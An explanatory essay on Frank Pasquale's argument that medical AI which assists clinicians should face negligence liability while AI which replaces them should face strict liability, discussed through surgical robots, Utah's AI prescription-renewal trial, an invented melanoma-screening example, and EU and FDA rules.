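# Frank Pasquale on medical AI, care robots and who should be liable for their errors

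## The difference between medical AI that assists a clinician and medical AI that replaces one

Frank Pasquale is a professor of law at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School who writes about the law of artificial intelligence, often in health care. His book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about the secret algorithms that firms use to control money and information. *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is about automation at work and proposes four rules for the people who build robots, in place of the three that Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots in 1942. The first, as worded in the book excerpt *The New Laws of Robotics*, is that robotic systems and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them".

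Pasquale accepts some replacement. He thinks robotic meatcutters make sense but has doubts about robotic day care. In his view, machines may take over dangerous or degrading work as long as the people who did it get fair compensation and a way into another role. But he thinks machines should make the work of others, including doctors and nurses, more valuable.

In *The Price of Autonomy* (2024), Pasquale applies that rule to lawsuits, working out who should pay when medical AI or a medical robot injures a patient. His argument uses a few terms from tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever caused the injury.

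### Fault and strict liability

Most lawsuits against doctors allege negligence, which is usually called malpractice when a professional commits it. A doctor is negligent if they harm a patient by falling below the standard of care, meaning the level of skill and caution of a competent professional in the circumstances. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove negligence, since patients sometimes die under excellent surgeons. The plaintiff has to prove both that the doctor did something a competent colleague would not have done and that this caused the harm.

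Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without being at fault. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. American courts apply a related rule to products. A company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the resulting injuries even if it took every reasonable precaution. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability is the wider body of law on injuries from defective products, and it includes both negligence and strict liability claims.

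Pasquale would hold makers of AI that assists clinicians liable for negligence, and makers of AI that replaces them strictly liable. The kind of product a company sold would therefore greatly affect how much it might have to pay for errors.

### One program that warns and one that blocks

Pasquale submitted the article to Taiwan's *Academia Sinica Law Journal* in July 2019. A version appeared in July 2022 as *Liability Standards for Medical Robotics and AI*, a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, and the journal published its version in March 2024. Most of the examples predate the chatbots that can now conduct a medical interview.

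Pasquale's article offers lawmakers two ideal types, which are pure, simplified categories that they can compare with real products. He cautions in a footnote that he uses cases from several common law countries as illustrations and does not try to map how judges currently handle medical AI.

Pasquale's main example is the software doctors use to order drugs. Suppose a doctor orders two pills that may interact badly. One program shows a warning, and the doctor decides what to do. This is complementary AI, because it helps a clinician who still makes the decision. Another program, which Pasquale places in the future, blocks the prescription. This is substitutive AI, because it does the clinician's work and no clinician can review or override it. The two programs could use the same database of drug interactions and be equally accurate, differing only in whether the doctor makes the final decision.

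Pasquale relies on more than the power to override, though the example may suggest that it is the whole test. When he imagines a fully autonomous anaesthesia machine, he stipulates that the staff around it cannot explain its operations, so it is not merely helping them. The test here seems to be understanding. When he discusses a sedation machine that reached the market, he is willing to count a doctor who is simply on hand in case of trouble, which is a test of presence. Override, understanding and presence usually go together, but in several real products they do not, and Pasquale does not say which should decide in those cases.

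### Surgical robots

The da Vinci surgical robot clearly assists the surgeon rather than replacing one. The surgeon sits at a console and moves small instruments inside the patient, while the machine adds light, reach and something like a second wrist. Every movement starts at the console, so the surgeon has nothing to override. According to Pasquale, surgeons perform over 80% of prostate operations robotically.

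Da Vinci's effect on understanding is slightly less simple. Surgeons who moved to it could no longer feel tissue under their hands, and had to learn to judge it on a screen by how fast it moved under the probe or how a blood vessel blanched when the metal touched it. So even a pure tool changes what a clinician knows, but the surgeon still makes the decision, and da Vinci counts as assisting on any of the three tests.

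The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitches tissue but leaves decisions to a human. In 2016 it stitched a pig's intestine together more evenly than experienced surgeons, although a surgeon first had to make the incision, take out the bowel and line up the pieces. By 2022, according to figures from its developers that Pasquale quotes, STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing task autonomously. A human operator chose among stitching plans that the software suggested, or approved a new one, and watched for missed stitches.

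The operator of STAR can refuse any plan, and stitches are about as easy to inspect as any machine's output. But the robot now does the sewing, which surgeons spend years learning. STAR still looks complementary, provided the operator can tell a good plan from a bad one. An operator who had never sewn a bowel by hand might not be able to, and the power to refuse a plan would then be of little use.

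Pasquale, following a 2016 review, thought it would be many years or decades before a robot performed an entire operation. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that a robot trained on videos of surgeons at work had completed one stage of gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 tasks, on eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with a patient's bleeding or breathing. If hospitals adopt such a robot with a surgeon standing by to override it, the override will help only if the surgeon can spot a wrong cut before the robot makes it.

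### A sedation machine with an anaesthetist on site

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Sedasys, a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored the patient's heart, blood pressure, oxygen and breathing, prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and adjusted the flow of the drug according to the results. As a condition of approval, the FDA required a practitioner trained in general anaesthesia to be on site and immediately available to the user.

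Pasquale describes Sedasys as a machine that assists anaesthesiologists, but the FDA's condition suggests otherwise. It requires an anaesthesia professional to be available *to the user*, so the user can be someone else. The specialist whose work the machine is doing may be down the corridor, and must be available but does not approve the doses and need not watch the readings behind them.

Pasquale admits that the safeguard "both reflects and complicates" his argument. He treats a doctor on standby as a secondary form of complementarity, behind the core case of a doctor who operates or supervises the machine. This seems too generous. He objects to substitutive AI because no skilled person stands between the technology and the patient. An anaesthetist who arrives after the patient has stopped breathing can limit the damage from a bad dose, but had no chance to prevent the dose itself. If standby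 were enough, a hospital could turn almost any autonomous machine into an assisting one by keeping a doctor in the building. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, before its use could settle the matter.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A more recent trial in Utah is a harder case than any in the article. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions there, under an agreement that waived some state rules for the trial. Patients pick from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

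During that short exchange, the software does much of what a doctor's office would do. It checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, looks for a more recent prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

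How much a doctor reviews depends on the phase of the trial. The phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

- In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the software sends the renewal itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
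- In phase three, physicians review a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals.

Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients, but the state has since tightened this rule. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and that the office must approve the move to phase two. The trial was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

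In phase one, Doctronic's software is complementary because a physician can stop any renewal. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals go out without a doctor looking at them, unless the software, the patient or a pharmacist refers the case to one. For those patients the software has replaced the doctor, even though it could be the same software as in phase one. Phase two is hard to classify because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can telephone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the pills.

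A physician's name is on every renewal, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that the physician may have approved it only "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". There is less oversight here than with the standby anaesthetist, who had to be in the building. The name gives an injured patient somebody to hold responsible, but it does not mean that a clinician checked the software's decision before it reached the patient.

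Officials have defended the whole program by pointing to phase one. In the state's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore cited the principle of "doctor, not device". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the trial's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That is a fair answer about phase one, but phase three is meant to end that review. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license".

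The state has since gone beyond renewals, which confirm a choice a doctor already made. In a trial that began in September 2026, an app from Nolla Health can write first prescriptions for acne creams, choosing the treatment itself from a preapproved set. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, as ASCO AI in Oncology reports in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

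### Doctors who approve without reading

Pasquale concedes that in some routine areas of medicine, the distinction between assisting a clinician and replacing one may become "more a difference of degree rather than kind". He compares it with trucking, where cruise control, automatic gears and blind-spot warnings each make the driver's job easier until a further improvement eliminates the need for a driver. He expected this in the long term. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets out the whole progression from assistance to replacement in three phases.

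A more serious problem for the distinction arises when a clinician could override the software but never does. If a doctor approves every renewal without reading it, the software still formally counts as complementary, even though it is making the decisions. Pasquale notes that manufacturers may want to keep humans in the loop partly to deflect liability. His own proposal would strengthen that motive, because adding a nominal reviewer could let a company face a negligence standard instead of strict liability.

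Early results from Utah suggest that physicians there were reading the software's recommendations rather than clicking through them, because they did not always accept them. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information in the others. When the software declined to renew, they thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

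Still, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Even by the end of September, the software had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data reported by the broadcaster KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic. The physicians also relied on information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, even a careful physician could miss it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

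The trial's measure of success also creates a perverse incentive. Doctronic's progress to phase two depends partly on how often physicians agree with the software. A physician who approved everything unread would produce perfect agreement, which would count as evidence that the software needed less review. To tell whether a physician had actually reviewed a case, a regulator or court would need to know how long the physician spent on it and whether he or she could see anything besides the software's notes. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the software, but the required figures don't include the time physicians spend.

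## Negligence for tools that assist, strict liability for systems that replace

### A surgical robot whose warning fails

Pasquale uses an imaginary surgical robot to test his rule for tools that assist. The robot's maker has added a "tendon avoidance subroutine", which works like a car's collision alarm. During an operation the sensors fail, no warning sounds, and the surgeon cuts a vital tendon. Pasquale notes that if a surgeon's hand slips with an ordinary scalpel, our intuition is to hold the surgeon mainly responsible. But this surgeon was relying on a feature that the maker sold to prevent this injury.

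American courts have several doctrines that would still point the patient towards the surgeon:

- Competent human intervention shifts liability from a device's maker to the professional who used it or could have stepped in.
- Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker does its duty to patients by adequately warning the professionals who use the product. A clear passage in the manual about sensor failures might be enough.
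- Under the captain of the ship doctrine, the surgeon in charge answers for mistakes that others make during the operation.

Contracts can have the same effect. A vendor may insist on a hold-harmless clause, in which the hospital agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for harm. Hospitals may also ask patients to waive their right to sue, but American courts are wary of such waivers. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one in 1963. A New York court did uphold one in 1979, for a patient whose only option was an experimental treatment.

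A contract can even protect a vendor from claims by someone who never signed it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Pasquale would let the patient with the cut tendon sue the robot's maker as well as the surgeon, and a court could divide the responsibility between them. Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, a shorter version of his argument, describes this as a sliding scale. The patient would have to prove that the maker was negligent, for example that it knew the sensors were unreliable and did nothing. Pasquale's main reason is that the maker has little incentive to improve the sensors if the surgeon always pays. A lawsuit also gives the patient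 a chance to find out how the maker tested them, unless a court dismisses the maker from the case at the start.

Read literally, Pasquale's rule would leave some patients worse off than they are under current law. If the sensor failed because the factory assembled it badly, the robot has a manufacturing defect, and American courts already hold makers strictly liable for those. Pasquale's rule would make this patient prove negligence. By contrast, Efthimios Parasidis, a legal scholar whom Pasquale cites, argues that courts should treat coding errors in clinical decision support software (which gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient) as manufacturing defects too. Strict liability would then cover many tools that only assist.

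### Why replacing the clinician would bring strict liability

For systems that replace a clinician, Pasquale would make the manufacturer, distributor and retailer all potentially liable without fault. He gives several reasons:

1. Medicine has long required a competent professional to supervise advanced technology.
2. A product that bypasses this supervision is defective and unreasonably dangerous, so strict product liability applies.
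3. Negligence would leave some victims with no remedy, because a vendor could answer that its system did as well as the doctors it replaced. Sometimes the accident also destroys the evidence of carelessness.
4. Strict liability would force vendors to disclose how well their systems work, and would slow down hospitals that want to replace clinicians too early in order to save money.

The claim that bypassing a clinician makes a product defective comes close to assuming its conclusion. Normally a plaintiff has to identify a flaw in the product, such as a design that a safer one could have replaced. If the missing clinician is the defect, every system that replaces a clinician is defective by definition, including one that makes half as many mistakes as the clinician. The claim that medicine requires supervision describes how doctors have worked up to now. It doesn't show that they should go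 on working that way, which is the point in dispute.

A plaintiff could avoid this by arguing that the safer design was the same software with a clinician reviewing its output, and then showing that the review would have prevented her injury. Whether the system was defective would then depend on the evidence, and some systems would pass the test, which Pasquale's wording does not allow.

Pasquale also draws on the theory of enterprise liability, which holds that businesses should bear the cost of accidents characteristic of their activities and spread it among the people who benefit. This is a better reason for compensating patients injured by a generally safe system, because it does not require the system to be defective. But tools that assist clinicians have characteristic accidents too, so the theory does not explain why strict liability should apply only to systems that replace them.

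Strict product liability applies to products, but American courts have tended to see software as a service. Pasquale asks them to reconsider this view for medical AI that replaces clinicians, because such software works as part of a larger system of people, hardware and data.

### Forty-seven missed melanomas

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A program examines photographs of skin and decides, without a clinician, who needs further tests. The people it screens include 1,000 with melanoma, 100 of whom belong to a group that is rare in the program's training data.

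| Patients with melanoma | AI misses | Clinicians would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from well-represented groups | 27 (3%) | 72 (8%) |
| 100 from the poorly represented group | 20 (20%) | 8 (8%) |
| All 1,000 | 47 (4.7%) | 80 (8%) |

The AI misses 33 fewer melanomas in total, but 12 more in the smaller group.

Under a negligence rule, each of the 20 patients would have to prove that the vendor fell below the standard of care. The vendor would point to the bottom row of the table and say that its program is better than the doctors it replaced. Pasquale thinks this defense could succeed, and then the 20 would recover nothing. He may be too pessimistic, because a patient could reply that the fair comparison is 20 against 8, or that a careful company would have tested the program on people like her before selling it. But she would still have to prove her case, and the vendor would hold most of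 the evidence.

Under strict liability, the vendor could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that the program did well on average. A patient would need to show that the program was defective because the vendor left out more representative data that was available, and that this caused the miss. If better data would have cut the error rate in her group to the 3% that the program achieves elsewhere, the program would have missed about 3 of these 100 patients instead of 20. Nobody could say which 3, but each of the 20 could argue that, with better data, the program would have had roughly an 85% chance of catching her cancer. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely than not. She could recover for the harm caused by the delay in treatment, which might be anything from very little to her death.

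The other 27 patients are a harder case for Pasquale. Poor data did not cause their misses, so they have a claim only if another defect did, or if the lack of a clinician counts as a defect. To claim on the second ground, each would have to show that a clinician would probably have found the cancer. Many could do so if the program and clinicians tend to miss different tumours. The vendor would then pay for many of the 27 misses and get no credit for sparing 45 other people in the same group.

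### How Pasquale would soften the rule

Pasquale would let the vendor compare its system with the existing standard of care, but only to seek lower damages after a court has found it liable. Against the 27, it could show an error rate of 3%, compared with 8% for clinicians. It would have no such argument against the 20, because Pasquale wants these comparisons to be "granular" enough to reveal harm to particular groups. To get the reduction, the vendor would have to disclose figures it might otherwise keep as a trade secret. Pasquale does not say how large the reduction should be.

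Pasquale would also accept legal caps on damages if strict liability were holding back valuable inventions, and he expects insurers to cover vendors much as they sell malpractice insurance to doctors. If a system's record is clearly at least as good as the standard of care, he thinks the government should pay the damages itself or offer the vendor cheap insurance. That standard, as he sees it, is usually a clinician working with a machine, which may be harder to beat than a clinician alone.

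One model is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which is funded by a tax on each dose and pays people who suffer side effects from vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A similar charge on each skin scan could compensate all 47 patients in the example without anyone having to call the software defective. But a vendor that pays the same small charge whatever its error rate has less reason to fix the problem that harmed the 20. Pasquale wanted strict liability partly to give vendors that reason, so he would need a charge that rises with a vendor's errors, or some other penalty.

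In a footnote, he makes an exception for less developed health systems that are short of doctors or other staff. If there is no human alternative, he asks, "why discourage direct access to a machine?" The exception is sensible but hard to confine to poorer countries. A patient in a rich country who faces an eight-month wait for a dermatologist also has no good human alternative in the meantime. American malpractice law already makes a similar allowance, since courts do not hold a doctor in a poorly equipped hospital to the standard expected in a well-equipped one.

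### Should a safer machine face a stricter rule than a doctor?

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott thinks the stricter rule is a mistake. In a 2018 article, he argued that if a supplier can show that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, the supplier should be liable only for negligence. Otherwise the law makes the safer option more expensive. In the melanoma example, a hospital that used doctors would face claims only for melanomas missed through carelessness, while the program's vendor could face claims even when nobody had been careless. If the extra cost kept the program off the market, 33 more people would go undiagnosed. Abbott's book, *The Reasonable Robot*, develops the wider principle of "AI legal neutrality", that the law should not favour either people or AI when they do the same work.

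Pasquale accepts that Abbott's approach might help self-driving cars but thinks medicine is different. Driving has a fairly simple goal, whereas medicine involves difficult trade-offs, such as whether to risk experimental knee surgery so that a patient might run again. He also thinks clinicians will be far more useful in guiding medical technology over the long term than safety drivers are in guiding cars, and strict liability would help keep clinicians in that role.

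This reply is stronger for decisions that depend on what the patient values, such as choosing a knee operation, than for factual questions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. And if the purpose of the rule is to keep clinicians in work because they improve the technology, more of today's patients may have their diagnoses missed for the sake of that improvement. That could still be worthwhile, but Pasquale would need evidence of how much clinicians contribute. Abbott himself doubts that AI will completely automate medical care, though he expects that fewer doctors will be needed.

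Pasquale also borrows an objection from Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* (2019). Courts can imagine how a reasonable person would behave because people are broadly alike, but AI systems are built in so many different ways that it is much harder to say what a "reasonable computer" would do. This makes it hard for a court to decide whether a particular error was negligent. The objection matters less for Abbott's first step, which only requires comparing the machine's results with those of people. Pasquale needs much the same comparison to decide when to reduce damages or spend public money.

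In practice, both proposals would lighten the burden on a vendor whose system beats the human standard. They differ mainly over patients whom such a system injures without anyone's fault. Abbott would leave them without compensation, while Pasquale would have the vendor or the public pay.

### The token clinician

As the Utah prescription trial suggests, a company can keep a doctor in the process without giving the doctor much to do. Suppose the melanoma program's vendor asks each hospital to have a dermatologist sign off on every result, and the dermatologist spends four seconds on each and never disagrees. The program still misses 47 melanomas. But on paper it now assists a clinician, so the 20 patients have to prove negligence, and the vendor can invoke competent human intervention and blame the dermatologist. This leaves the patients worse off than if no dermatologist had reviewed the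 results.

Pasquale sees part of this danger. He wants legal reform to prevent "opportunism built around excessively deflective doctrines", and he would not let the dermatologist's signature protect the vendor completely. But he does not say how much a clinician must do before the more lenient rule applies to the vendor. A court could make the vendor prove that the dermatologist really reviewed the results.

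### What American doctors want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, agrees with Pasquale about what AI is for. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. But its proposals on liability differ from his.

On 29 October the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, it also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a doctor or hospital cover the vendor's losses. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that much of AI's development and deployment is outside physicians' control, so they should not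 have to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible for harmful errors by any product it requires doctors to use. Bettelheim gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check.

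Pasquale looks at whether the software replaced the clinician, while the AMA looks at who controlled it and who insisted on using it. The AMA's approach better handles the case of the dermatologist who has four seconds per scan, because it traces the decision to the hospital that set the pace. It also covers assisting tools, where Pasquale would leave the surgeon open to a lawsuit.

Combining the AMA's shield for doctors with Pasquale's negligence rule for assistive tools could leave injured patients without compensation. If the surgeon with the failed tendon warning used the robot as intended, the surgeon would not be liable, and the patient could recover from the maker only by proving negligence. If the maker had been careful, the patient would get nothing from either. Shielding doctors therefore makes more sense if the makers of their tools are strictly liable or a fund compensates injured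 patients.

### The EU's answer

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to both kinds of medical AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

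A European patient will still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The absence of a clinician does not automatically make a product defective, so the directive avoids the circular step in Pasquale's argument. When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider its failure to do so, which would help the patient whose surgeon never heard the tendon warning.

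The directive also deals with several of the problems that led Pasquale to strict liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the patient presents a plausible claim, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A company cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce what it owes her because a third party, such as a surgeon, also contributed to the harm.

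A European vendor would gain much less from adding a token clinician, since the same rule applies with or without one. The 20 melanoma patients would have a good case if they could show that people in their group were entitled to expect a program that worked for them. A vendor can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but gaps in training data are well known. The 27 patients would probably find it harder to show a defect, because the program misses only 3% of melanomas in patients like them. The directive creates no public fund to compensate them.

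## Why clinicians should review what diagnostic software recommends

In both of his liability rules, Pasquale assumes that patients are better off when a clinician oversees the AI used in their care. He gives five reasons, only some of which would still hold if AI became more accurate than doctors.

One reason is that outsiders find it hard to learn how well medical AI works. Pasquale expects buyers of self-driving cars to see fairly clear safety data, whereas data on autonomous medical equipment will be "more opaque and contested". He notes that device makers have skewed research in their own favour, and that patients went on receiving some joint replacements for years after serious safety concerns arose. But surgeons implanted those joints, so expert involvement was not enough to protect patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot work out an undisclosed error rate. Pasquale's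 earlier Robohub essay, *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016), goes further and argues that doctors should be able to inspect a tool's data, limit where it is used and demand results that don't disadvantage particular groups. Even a very accurate system would need this scrutiny, if only to establish that it was accurate, but the scrutiny doesn't require a doctor to check every diagnosis.

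Treatment also involves value judgments, as in Pasquale's example of the risky knee operation. Better AI could estimate the odds for each option more accurately, but it could not determine how much running should matter to the patient. This reason for review would hold however accurate the software became, though it applies to choosing a treatment and not to reading a brain scan.

Pasquale also thinks automation needs a skilled backup. He borrows an example from the economist David Autor. Car factories use robots to install windshields, but repair shops use technicians, because replacing a broken windshield takes more adaptability than robots have. Even a fully autonomous robot surgeon would need a human surgeon to take over when something unexpected happened. The case for a human backup would weaken as AI improved but would not disappear, because a system with an excellent average record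 can still fail on an unusual patient. The backup also depends on surgeons operating often enough to keep their skills.

Patients also need advice from someone other than the vendor, because most people cannot judge conflicting medical studies and companies can take advantage of that. This advice matters even when a product is accurate, since an accurate product can still be sold to people who don't need it. Clinicians can fill this role only if they are independent, and Doctronic's own physicians in Utah were not.

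Pasquale's last reason is political. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine *Commonweal*, he argued that professions distribute power over a field among the people who work in it. Building a robot doctor takes so much data and money that a few technology firms would gain great influence over medicine, whereas many more developers could make tools for doctors and nurses. Greater accuracy would not reduce the firms' influence, and might increase it by making hospitals more dependent on the best system. But it is hard to justify a missed cancer to a patient by pointing to a fairer distribution of power. Competition law or public ownership might limit the firms' influence with less harm to patients.

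The strongest reasons therefore don't show that a doctor should check each diagnosis. Pasquale's case for that depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes.

### Software that a doctor can explain

To catch a mistake, a doctor usually needs to know why the software made its recommendation. American law uses a similar idea to decide which clinical decision support software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions, which appear in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

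- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

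A program that reads brain scans is therefore a regulated device however well it explains itself.

In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* (2022), the health law scholar Barbara Evans and Pasquale saw a loophole in the condition about independent review. The condition depends on what the developer intends, and the FDA's drafts of 2017 and 2019 offered no way to check whether doctors could follow the more complex programs. A developer could declare its software explainable and add a label telling doctors not to rely on it. The developer could then avoid FDA regulation, argue in court that the software was a service, and blame any doctor who had relied on the software. Because the FDA regulates products, a state court will probably treat a program as a product if the agency treats it as a medical device, and injured patients can then bring product liability claims.

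Evans and Pasquale propose a lawsuit to close the loophole. Suppose a program that recommends doses of blood thinner is sold on the promise that doctors can review its reasoning. If a patient bleeds badly after taking the recommended dose, her lawyer could ask the doctor in court how the program arrived at it. If the doctor cannot say, the program has departed from its intended design, which is the legal test for a manufacturing defect, and its maker would be strictly liable.

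This argument is clever, but a court might resist it. A typical manufacturing defect affects one item, such as a cracked bottle, while every copy of a program is the same. The doctor may also have failed to read a good explanation on the screen. The patient would still have to prove that a doctor who understood the recommendation would have rejected it.

The proposal also seems to conflict with Pasquale's later rule. Under that rule, the maker of the dosing program should be liable only for negligence, because the program merely advises, but the proposal makes the maker strictly liable. The two positions are consistent if software that a doctor cannot understand doesn't count as assisting the doctor. Whether the doctor can understand the software would then matter more than whether the doctor can override it, and many products now treated as assistants would be subject to strict liability.

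### How strict is strict liability for bad data?

In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019), Pasquale argued that companies should owe legal duties over the data they use to build AI, and should pay punitive damages if they use faulty data repeatedly or wilfully. Evans and Pasquale use part of this idea to support a second kind of lawsuit. They treat the choice of training data as a design decision, so a program trained on data that poorly represents its patients could have a design defect.

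For complex products, courts usually require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A developer could almost always have used a larger or more representative dataset. The jury would have to decide whether doing so would have been reasonable, given the cost, the delay and the availability of the data. Evans and Pasquale admit that this makes such claims look a lot like negligence, which is why they put the word "strict" in quotation marks.

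Their admission narrows the gap between Pasquale's two liability rules. If the melanoma patients from the poorly represented group sued, much of the vendor's evidence that it had been careful would again be relevant to what counts as "reasonable".

A design claim would still help patients in some ways. They could sue any company in the chain of sale, and a contract between the vendor and the hospital could not waive their rights. Many states judge negligence by what is customary, so a vendor whose competitors all used equally poor data might escape a negligence claim but still lose a design claim.

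### The FDA's looser guidance

The FDA finalised its guidance in 2022, then relaxed it on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

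The FDA also asks developers for less detail about how their software works. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that a summary of the general approach may now be enough, with the most useful information first so that doctors aren't overwhelmed. A doctor could read such a summary and still be unable to explain why the program chose a particular patient's dose. A developer could therefore satisfy the FDA and still lose the lawsuit that Evans and Pasquale propose.

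Lawyers disagree about how the change affects the legal status of software that gives a single recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger think it is still a device that the FDA is choosing not to regulate, in which case a patient could still argue that it is a product. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), thinks the software can now count as exempt, which would weaken that argument.

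When the FDA decides whether a doctor can really review a recommendation, it considers how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must act. The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment without good evidence. Cooley complains that the FDA cites only one article to support this concern, published by an aerospace institute in 2004.

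The FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. This would give regulators a scale instead of Pasquale's two categories, and let them treat an autonomous acne app more leniently than an autonomous anaesthesia machine.

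### Do doctors improve on the software?

The best evidence for AI that assists doctors comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

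In one trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to earlier results from the trial. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

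An earlier Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023), did make that comparison. Two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from about 55,000 women. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI alone found 246, and one radiologist with the AI found 261. The AI and the radiologist evidently missed different cancers. The AI-alone figure still involved some human review, because radiologists discussed every suspicious mammogram before recalling a woman for tests.

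GPT-4 alone did better than doctors on difficult written cases, but giving doctors access to it barely helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of cases to work through. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

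*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) found a much larger gap. An AI system diagnosed 80% of a set of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were not allowed to search the internet or ask a colleague, which they would do at work. In both studies, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the findings, which is a large part of a doctor's job. But the models were much weaker than today's.

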